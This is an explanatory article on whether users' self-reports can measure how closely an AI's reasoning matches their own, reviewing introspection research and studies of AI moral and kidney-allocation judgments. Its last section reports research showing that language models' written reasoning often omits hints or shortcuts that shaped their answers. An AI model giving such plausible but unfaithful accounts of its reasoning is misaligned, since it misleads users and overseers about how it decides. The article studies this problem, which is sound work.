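# Asking Users Whether an AI Reasons as They Do: Self-Report as a Measure of Cognitive Alignment

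## What it means to ask a user whether an AI reasons as they do

Cognitive alignment is the degree to which an AI system's actual decision process matches the reasoning its user uses, or would use with enough time and information. The question of how well they match arises wherever a system recommends or decides on someone's behalf, for instance when a program ranks patients for a transplant or screens job applications. The simplest way to answer it is to ask users how well the AI's reasoning matches their own. Their response is a self-report, meaning a person's own answer to a question about their mind or experience. It directly measures only perceived alignment, which is how well the user feels the AI's reasoning matches theirs, whether or not it does.

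Other authors use the phrase "cognitive alignment" more loosely. In *LCAM*, Reani and Tian (2026) describe five layers of fit between a chatbot and a conversation. The cognitive layer concerns whether users can reason with what the system gives them, so a tutoring program could do well on it even if it works nothing like its pupil's mind. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the sense used here in *CogInstrument*. They built a planning tool that draws the user's reasoning as an editable graph, and they want alignment to cover the structure of that reasoning as well as the final output.

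### Same answer, different reasons

Outcome agreement means that the AI and the user reach the same decisions, whether or not their reasons match. It is much easier to check than cognitive alignment but can be a misleading substitute for it, as a study of moral judgment shows. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five language models with two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. The models and the participants rated a physician who had either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For the smaller sample, the models' average ratings of the physician's character correlated with the human averages at 0.90 to 0.95.

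People and the models differed in how they rated the physician's motives. When he spoke up rather than staying silent, people's ratings of his wish to help others barely changed (−0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model's rating rose, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People's ratings of hostility towards a colleague rose by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes. The high correlations rest on only four averages each. The motive ratings are also outputs, so Wu and Dreher do not claim to have observed how the models compute anything. Still, the result shows that matching verdicts are not enough to infer matching reasons.

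Easy cases can hide differences between how an AI and a person reason. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. The models mostly sided with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits. They diverged from the majority when several attributes conflicted, because they ranked the attributes differently. A test made up only of one-attribute comparisons would have rated many of these models as good matches.

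Sharing values is also different from reasoning alike. Two doctors may both want to save as many years of life as possible and to be fair to people who have waited a long time. One adds up a weighted score for each patient. The other sets a minimum expected benefit and ranks the patients who meet it by time waited. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences in interviews with 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Half of them applied thresholds or other non-linear rules to the patients' attributes, and some counted points in each patient's favour. A standard linear model fitted to such a person's choices may predict many of them correctly and still not decide as the person does.

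### Why anyone wants it

*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the fullest case for cognitive alignment and calls for practical methods of making AI mirror human reasoning. It argues that many people prefer to delegate to a system that reasons as they would, and that for some high-stakes uses this may be the only kind of system that certain people, organisations or governments will trust to act alone. It does not claim that such AI is always best. Familiar reasoning should be easier to follow, and a user who can follow it can better predict where the system will fail. In ethical matters, some users also want the system to act for the right reasons, and are not satisfied by good results reached through reasoning unlike their own. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins,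 Keswani and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interviewee in the kidney study who said of AI systems that "they don't think like a human".

Some of the supporting evidence comes from medicine. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists trusted a diagnostic system more when it gave explanations in their own terms. According to Keswani and colleagues, that trust also rose with the overlap between the doctor's explanation and the machine's.

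Measurement matters because this evidence leaves a gap. Users' trust responds to the explanation they see, which may be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the AI's decision. A plausible explanation is one that a person finds convincing or familiar, whether or not it is faithful. A system that reasons differently from its user but gives a plausible explanation could therefore earn the same trust as one that reasons as the user does. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stricter standard from Jacovi and colleagues (2021), under which a user gains "intrinsic trust" only by understanding the model's true reasoning process and finding that it matches the reasoning the user regards as agreeable.

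Some people object to the goal itself because they think trust should rest on performance alone. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but reply that some people will still refuse to delegate to a system whose reasoning is alien to them. Another objection is that cognitive alignment must reduce accuracy. Early evidence suggests otherwise, since the models that Cousins and colleagues built to follow human decision rules matched or beat earlier models at predicting people's kidney choices. The hardest objection to answer is that a close cognitive match probably means shared blind spots. Keswani and colleagues partly concede that a system that reasons differently can catch errors its user would miss.

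### The pilot survey

Keswani and colleagues ran a pilot because they knew of no earlier work that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think like them. They recruited 150 US participants through Prolific, an online panel, and excluded eight whose completion times were extreme. The participants read about three types of AI, all described as equally accurate. Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately explain to the user how it reached its output. Machine-Reasoning AI can, but its process is very different from the user's usual one and may feel foreign. Human-Reasoning AI can too, and its process is designed to mirror that of a thoughtful, informed person.

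Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. They then chose among the three types of AI for each of 16 domains. A statistically significant majority picked Human-Reasoning AI in five domains, including advice on a moral dilemma, the allocation of scarce medical resources, bail decisions and the choice of military targets. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for software troubleshooting, investment risk and credit-card fraud, and towards the process-hidden type for weather forecasts and scheduling. In separate questions about autonomous vehicles and kidney allocation, over a quarter rated it "essential" that the AI decide similarly to how they would with sufficient time and information, and about another quarter rated it very desirable.

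These figures support a modest conclusion. Imagining one scenario is an easy criterion to meet. The description of Human-Reasoning AI refers to "a thoughtful, informed person", who need not be the respondent, so the 16-domain comparison is about human-like reasoning in general, and only the later questions are about reasoning like the respondent's own. In many of the free-text answers, respondents wanted any explanation at all ("I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion"), which Machine-Reasoning AI would also provide.

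The pilot also relies on self-report. Participants said what they would want from systems they had not used, and the survey's descriptions made one option sound warmer than the others. People may well know their preferences better than their reasoning, but doubts about self-reports of how an AI reasons also apply, to some extent, to the survey's evidence that people care about this.

### From reasoning to a rating

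Keswani and colleagues describe asking users how well an AI's reasoning matches their own as one simple way to measure cognitive alignment. But they note that users can be mistaken, deliberately give false reports, or unintentionally lean towards what they think others want to hear. Keswani and colleagues would therefore combine self-report with other kinds of evidence.

Researchers already ask users questions of this sort. A Japanese survey by Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, included the item "The thought process is similar to mine". Wang and colleagues asked users of their planning tool to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement "I trusted that the system accurately represented my reasoning". In Shibuya's survey, users compared the AI's thought process with their own, though he states that the item measures their perception and not a property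 of the AI's response. Users of the planning tool judged whether the system got their reasoning right, which it could do while producing its own suggestions quite differently. The statement they rated was also worded in terms of trust.

To answer the item about similar thought processes well, a user has to do five things:

1. know her own reasoning;
2. know the AI's reasoning;
3. compare the two;
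4. turn the comparison into a point on the scale;
5. report that point sincerely.

Mistakes can enter at every step except the last. The user may be wrong about her own reasoning, since people do not observe how their decisions form. She may also be wrong about the AI's reasoning, which she knows mainly through its outputs and explanations, and those explanations can be inaccurate. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that the attribute a language model named as decisive matched the one inferred from its pattern of choices in 61.0% of cases, though some of the disagreement may be slight because two attributes can be almost equally important. Comparing the two is also hard, because the user and the AI may consider the same attributes but combine them by different rules, and the user has to decide whether that counts as "similar". Finally, people use rating scales differently,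 so two users who see the same degree of similarity may rate it 5 and 6.

Misdirection enters only when the user reports, because she has reached one view and gives another. The unintentional lean is harder to place. Psychologists distinguish two forms of it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself, and demand effects are changes in answers caused by what participants think the researcher hopes to find. Either can affect which point on the scale the user chooses or what she finally reports. Because the lean is unintentional, it may also affect how she remembers her own reasoning.

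The steps can also affect one another in other ways. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), 20 participants compared charts of their self-reported values with charts that a language model had inferred, and could read the model's reasons for each score. Five preferred the model's chart to their own. Some found the reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. The study concerned values, but the same could happen with reasoning. A user who studies the AI's explanation to judge the match may change her account of how she decides, which would improve the match without any change in the AI. The scale itself can also distort answers. One participant said she would "always pick something in the middle", which she attributed to Korean response norms.

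### An invented example

In a made-up example, a doctor's rankings of kidney patients depend on three attributes: expected life-years gained, time on the waiting list, and age. An attribute's weight is how much it counts in a decision, and here the weights add up to 1. The doctor believes that age plays no part in her rankings, but it does. The AI relies mostly on age, and its explanation leaves age out.

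| | Life-years | Waiting time | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's actual weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Doctor's weights as she believes them to be | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AI's actual weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AI's weights according to its explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The overlap between two sets of weights can be defined as 1 minus half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no attribute in common. The actual weights differ by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8, so the true overlap is 0.6. But the doctor compares the weights she believes she uses with the weights in the explanation. These are identical, so the felt overlap is 1.0, and if she is sincere she will tick the top of the scale.

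If the doctor sees the AI's actual weights and is wrong only about her own, the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and the felt overlap is 0.4, which is too low. If she knows her own weights and is wrong only about the AI's, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the felt overlap is 0.8, which is too high. The effects of the two errors don't simply add up. The first alone lowers the figure by 0.2 and the second alone raises it by 0.2, but together they raise it by 0.4 because both hide the same attribute, age. This combination is plausible, since a doctor might prefer not to find age in her own reasoning and the writer of a reassuring explanation might leave it out.

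Checking whether the doctor and the AI choose the same patients might not expose the problem. Let each patient have a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute, with a higher age score for a younger patient. If one patient scores higher than another on all three, the doctor and the AI both choose that patient, whatever their weights. They can disagree only when each patient scores higher on at least one attribute. Suppose one patient scores 0.9 for life-years, 0.6 for waiting time and 0.2 for age, and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The doctor's actual weights give totals of 0.67 and 0.53, so she picks the older patient. The AI's weights give 0.42 and 0.72, so it picks the younger one. If young patients also tend to have the most life-years to gain, as one would expect, cases like this may be uncommon, and the doctor could work beside the system for a long time before seeing one.

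Real decisions are more complicated than a set of three weights. Some people in the kidney interviews, for example, treated the number of a patient's dependants as "none or any", which no single weight can represent. The overlap formula also counts every difference alike, and users may not. A small weight on a factor they ignore can matter more to them than a large difference elsewhere. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who were willing to delegate triage to colleagues with a somewhat different tolerance for personal risk. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group.

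### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

The number a user gives can be thought of as a sum:

rating = actual match + bias + noise

Averaging many answers reduces noise, which is random error, but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If single answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of only 0.1 point. But if all 100 people also tend to answer a full point too high, their average will still be a full point too high.

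Whether a mistake adds noise or bias depends partly on whether respondents share it. If doctors misjudge how much weight they give each factor, but in different directions, their errors will largely cancel across a group. But they all read explanations from the same AI, so if those explanations leave out age, every doctor will misunderstand the AI in the same way. Surveying more doctors would then make the result more precise without removing the bias.

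The user's own reasoning can also change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose between kidney patients over three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. The paper argues that not all of these changes were random, because they were associated with how difficult people found the case and how many attributes they used, and some participants markedly changed the importance they gave to different attributes. A user who rates the match at 6 one week and 4 the next may be answering carelessly, or her ratings may correctly reflect a change in how she decides.

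Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, for instance across repeated askings or across several items meant to measure the same thing. Validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Noise makes a measure less reliable, and an unreliable measure cannot be very valid. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, because people who share a bias can give consistent answers. For example, a hundred doctors who made the same two mistakes as the invented doctor would agree almost perfectly that the AI reasons as they do.

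Wu and Dreher found this difference in their data. They computed Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related items move together and has a maximum of 1. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 for people and from 0.82 to 0.99 for language models. By this measure, the models answered the questionnaire as consistently as people did, even though they attributed different motives to the physician. One model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was so consistent that its ratings of the physician's sense of duty did not vary in two of the four conditions.

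## Mistakes about one's own reasoning

To judge whether an AI reasons as she does, a user needs to know how she reasons. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know this. Much of the doubt goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They argued that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, often using theories about behaviour shared within their culture, though they may feel that they are looking inward.

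Suppose someone says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that she asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no one she strongly disliked was there. Her answer may still be right. They predict that such reports will be correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is hard to notice or sounds unlikely. They also predict that an outsider who knows the situation will explain her enjoyment about as accurately as she does, because both rely on the same general beliefs about why people enjoy parties.

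### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked. Position doesn't sound like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, the way knit or sheerness does.

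People can also say that something influenced them when it didn't. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted much the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a common idea of what makes a scene moving. Such shared errors add bias as well as noise to an average rating.

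Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, and some cited details that only this face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call the effect choice blindness.

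### What the critics say

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own studies. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and the shoppers did give the interviewer worried glances. In some studies, participants may have been right that something else mattered more than the factor the researchers varied. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. Finally, they asked ordinary people for reasons seconds or minutes after the event and did not test people who had been paying close attention to their own thinking, so the experiments cannot show that accurate reports are impossible.

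*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings experiment, raises a more basic objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper could correctly report that she compared the four pairs and that the last one felt best, yet be wrong about why it felt best. This distinction helps the case for self-report, because cognitive alignment is mostly about the process: which features of a case a person considers and how she combines them. But if the order of the options changes her decisions, a description of her reasoning that leaves out order will still predict some of them wrongly.

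Critics also questioned the statistics. Nisbett had run an experiment with Nancy Bellows to test whether outsiders can tell what influences a judgment as well as the people who make it. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed what the effects would be. Nisbett and Bellows took the results as support for the theory. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

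The choice-blindness experiment also has other possible explanations. Participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar faces they picked a few seconds earlier, which would not necessarily mean they were unaware of their reasons when they chose. Some may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. Others may have described tastes they really have, since someone who likes earrings can truthfully say so about either woman. The experiment does show that people can give a fluent and apparently sincere explanation of a choice they never made, but it doesn't measure how often they do this when nobody has swapped the photographs.

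### A hundred choices and a report

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies and analysed about 240 per study after exclusions. Every participant made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies, the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

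Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said how far each one matched what they had done:

- deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest;
- treating every attribute they considered as equally important;
- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much.

The researchers then fitted computational models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each attribute and which of six methods they had most probably used. One method was the full weighted sum of the attributes, and the other five were built from the shortcuts. The researchers scored each person's self-knowledge by comparing these estimates with the person's own account.

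| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with her fitted ones. The second row matters because about half the participants in the home studies decided on one attribute alone. They could score close to 1 by naming that attribute, but leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. Participants were worse at naming their method, though guessing would have been right only about 17% of the time.

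These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for weights. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. On average, they predicted that 36% of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

High accuracy alone does not refute Nisbett and Wilson's theory. The attributes in the table were easy to notice and plausible reasons for choosing a home, so the theory also predicts accurate reports here, but it does not predict that choosers would do better than outsiders. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of about 420 new participants all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The choosers had received no such bonus but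 were still more accurate. For homes, the average correlation was about 0.63 for observers and 0.80 for choosers, and for films it was about 0.32 for observers and 0.57 for choosers.

The choosers may have had this advantage because they already knew their own tastes, rather than through introspection. Someone who lives in Manhattan, for example, might already know that she will give up space for location. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled the chooser demographically were no more accurate about her. They agree that the question remains open. The answer may not matter much for measuring cognitive alignment, because a user who already knows how much weight she gives each factor can report it just as usefully as one who observes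 herself deciding.

### Why older studies found less self-knowledge

Studies from the 1970s and 1980s also compared reported weights with weights estimated from choices, and mostly found a weaker match. Morris and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the earlier researchers' assumption that everyone decides by a full weighted sum. In the new studies, only 40% of participants decided this way.

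This assumption can make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose a renter compares two homes on commute, size and kitchen, and chooses the one that is better on more of these features. With each feature scored from 0 to 1, home A is better by 0.1 on commute and 0.1 on size, while home B is better by 0.8 on kitchen. She chooses home A and accurately says that all three features count equally for her.

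A researcher who wrongly assumes that she uses a weighted sum will reject her accurate description of herself. With equal weights, home B would have won easily, since its advantage of 0.8 exceeds home A's combined advantage of 0.2. If commute and size have the same weight as each other, home A gets the higher total only when the kitchen has less than a quarter of that weight. If many of her choices look like this one, the researcher will conclude that she hardly cares about kitchens and does not realise it.

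The newer models can be wrong in similar ways. They assume that a person always uses the same weights and method, and that the importance of one attribute does not depend on another. Some people in the kidney interviews used thresholds, which none of the six methods represents directly. Morris and colleagues argue that a poorly fitting model adds noise to the comparison, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than measured.

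### Why simple choices may flatter people

That argument covers errors in the model, but it does not show that people are as accurate about other kinds of decision. The task made self-knowledge easier in several ways. The table named every attribute that could matter, and the questions afterwards used the same names. Participants therefore never had to discover what had influenced them, which the shoppers failed to do with the stockings. The instructions told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and a seven-second delay before each choice discouraged clicking through. Many also settled on simple strategies, which are probably easier to describe.

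Few real decisions come in this form. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to recognise an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled the attribute out. They also warn that people may have motives to stay unaware of social biases in their choices, or to hide them. Both tasks used the same kind of table, but the correlation was lower for films, which suggests that even a change of subject can make a large difference.

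Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested reasoning ability, attention, experience and several questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, but none of these reliably predicted who would be accurate. A user's belief that she knows herself well is therefore weak evidence that she does.

### What people say they value in an AI's answers

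Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied a task closer to judging an AI than choosing a rental home from a table. They used PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses have qualities such as being factual, safe, creative or helpful. The participants then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

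If people know what they value, those who rank factuality highly should give factual answers a larger bonus than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues first measured each quality using simple features of the text. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and phrases expressing caution for safety. With these measures, the average effect of stated priorities across seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

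Chen and colleagues then measured the same qualities using the average score that other participants had given each language model for factuality, safety and so on. The effect rose to 0.93 when they estimated it separately, and to 0.85 when they included all their measures in one analysis. People who said they valued a quality did tend to prefer models that others rated highly on it. This was more than a general liking for good models, because the average effect fell to −0.06 when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

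Most of the text measures were poor stand-ins for the qualities, so the first result does not prove that people do not know their own minds. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with how factual people found an answer once the analysis took other features into account. Such a measure can miss the preference of someone who values factual answers, knows that she does, and rewards them consistently. The second result also needs careful interpretation, because averages over many raters are more stable than measurements of single answers, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others.

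The survey never mentioned length or formatting, but both were related to how participants judged answers. Length had the strongest relationship with ratings of any measured feature. With the other measured features held constant, answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was factual may be accurately reporting her impression without knowing that the answer's length helped create it.

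This suggests that people describe their reasoning in terms of the qualities they perceive, and much less in terms of the concrete cues behind those perceptions. But people seem able to report on a concrete feature once it has bothered them enough to complain about it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight later, while participants' priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict the weight they gave it.

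A question about whether an AI reasons "like you" does not specify which level of reasoning to compare. Suppose a user and an AI both try to pick the most factual of several answers. The user judges factuality partly by length, while the AI checks for cited sources. She could reasonably say that they reason alike, because they look for the same quality. But they use different cues, so they may disagree when a short answer has good sources and a long one has none.

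### A target that moves

Even a user who describes her reasoning perfectly describes only how she reasons that day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Its repeated cases included three clear ones, on which almost everyone agreed, and three controversial ones. People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time in the clear cases and 12 to 14% of the time in the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six.

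Carelessness does not seem to explain this. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials. In the controversial cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own estimated weights. Boerstler and colleagues note that some participants may have been indifferent. An indifferent person can pick different patients on different days without any change in how she reasons.

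*Moral Change or Noise?*, which found reversals at a similar rate, also shows that consistent people are not necessarily better at describing themselves. Keswani and colleagues asked those who had finished all five sessions to score how strongly each of eight attributes had influenced them, and compared these scores with the importance estimated from their choices. The gap was largest among people whose answers were the most stable. Keswani and colleagues think these people based their choices on very few attributes but reported several more as relevant. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the attributes instead. Asking for a score on every attribute may itself encourage people to claim too many.

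Instability limits how high any score for the match between a person and an AI can go. Consider someone who gives her usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time and the opposite answer 14% of the time, at random. An AI that always gives her usual answer will agree with her in 86% of cases. No AI can do better unless it can predict when she will waver. Now suppose another AI copies her process exactly, wavering included. It agrees with her only when both give the usual answer or both give the unusual one:

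0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76

The AI that reasons more like the user gets the lower score. A researcher who expected a perfect match to score 100% would conclude that neither AI reasons exactly as the user does, and would rank the two in the wrong order.

Scores based on a person's estimated decision rule have a similar limit. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Part of the disagreement arises because each model learns from only 60 choices. When the researchers replaced the participants with a simulated person who always followed the same rule, agreement was still only 88.6%. The nine-point gap suggests that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

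Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, not much less than models of the same person from different sessions. The comparison slightly understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used data from all of their sessions. Still, an AI fitted to someone's choices in one session may resemble her later self only slightly more than it resembles a stranger.

The practical effect varies from person to person. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Errors for the least stable group also usually became more frequent as time passed after training.

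### When to trust users about themselves

Users are most believable when they report which named attributes mattered in decisions they have just made. A doctor who ranks patients from a table with eight columns is much like the people choosing homes, so if she says waiting time mattered most to her, she is probably right. A doctor who works from letters and conversations is more like the shoppers with the stockings. The tone of a referral letter or the order of the files could sway her, and she would have no particular reason to suspect either.

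Users find it harder to report how they combine attributes than how much weight they give each one. In all three studies by Morris and colleagues, fewer than half the participants correctly identified their method, even with plain-language descriptions of the shortcuts. This is a serious gap in self-reports of cognitive alignment, which depends on the rule for combining attributes as well as on the weights. A user therefore deserves more trust when she says an AI "cares about the same things" than when she says it "thinks the same way".

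Her account is also more reliable for clear cases than for close ones. Most people answer clear cases the same way every time, so a description given today will probably still hold next week. But her answers change in close cases, which reveal more about how she trades one attribute against another.

Mistakes that differ from person to person largely cancel across a group, but they remain in a single user's rating. No questionnaire can yet identify people who know themselves well, so one doctor's rating of an AI could be based on an almost perfect account of her own reasoning or one worse than a guess.

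## Mistakes about the AI's reasoning

Even a doctor who knew exactly how she ranks patients would have to infer how the AI ranks them, because she sees only which patient it recommends and perhaps an explanation.

People face a similar problem with each other. A doctor can't observe a colleague's reasoning, but she can assume that his mind works roughly as hers does, so if he describes a familiar line of thought, he has probably followed one. That assumption is much riskier with a language model, which has learned from human writing to produce human-sounding reasons, whatever computation it actually performs.

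Other AI systems give no reasons in words. Keswani and colleagues note that developers often predict people's choices with neural networks, whose workings nobody can read directly. Separate tools can estimate which factors most affected a single decision, but there is usually no clear way to turn these estimates into a full account of how the network decides. Keswani and colleagues also cite evidence that even experts often misunderstand AI explanations, and that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods on whether people understand them.

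### Convincing explanations and true ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advised against using people's ratings of an explanation's quality to test whether it is faithful, because people can judge only whether it is plausible.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, while it added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network did ordinary addition, while others worked like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying, and did not mention the lookup table.

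Most people learned to add that way at school, so a user asked to rate the statement "The thought process is similar to mine" would recognise her own method and agree. She would be mistaken, because the model described her method but used a different one. Her rating shows that the explanation is plausible, but it is almost no evidence of whether the explanation is faithful, because a model trained on human writing will tend to describe human methods whether or not it uses them.

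Barez and colleagues ask that a faithful explanation include all the causes that mattered and describe correctly how they led to the answer. It does not have to list every computation. A stated step fails this test if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. An explanation also fails if it leaves out an important cause, as the invented kidney system's explanation left out age.

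Omissions are especially hard for a user to notice. A careful reader can tell that something is missing if a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm and a few lines later uses the correct figure, 13 cm. But if an explanation leaves out a shortcut the model took, the remaining steps can still be coherent, and Barez and colleagues think that only examining the model's internals would reveal the gap.

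### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence that these steps can mislead. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

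Those models are long out of date, and developers now train models to reason at length before answering. Researchers usually test such models by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint when it influenced the model. In tests by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

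More recent results are better but uneven. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different grading method put the average at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against about 39% in the tests by Chen, Benton and colleagues and 59% in a study by Chua and Evans (2025). The rate depends on the hints and the grading as well as on the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up earlier research by calling reasoning models more faithful than other models "but far from perfect".

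What a user can infer from a rate of about 70% depends on how often the factor matters. Suppose a factor influences 20 of an AI's 100 decisions, and the explanations mention it in 70% of those 20. Then 86 explanations do not mention the factor, but it influenced 6 of those 86 decisions. A user who assumes that an unmentioned factor played no part will be wrong about 7% of the time. If the factor instead influences 80 decisions, 44 explanations will not mention it, and she will be wrong about 24 of them, which is more than half. Reading many explanations would help her, since 56 of the 100 would mention the factor, but this works only if the omissions are haphazard and not if the explanations always leave the factor out.

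Hint tests also have limits as a measure of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests can also miss unfaithfulness, because a model may mention the hint and still leave out some other cause that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), who found unfaithful reasoning in leading models without planting any hints. They looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "Yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. At least one answer must be wrong, so any argument for it that looks sound is suspect.

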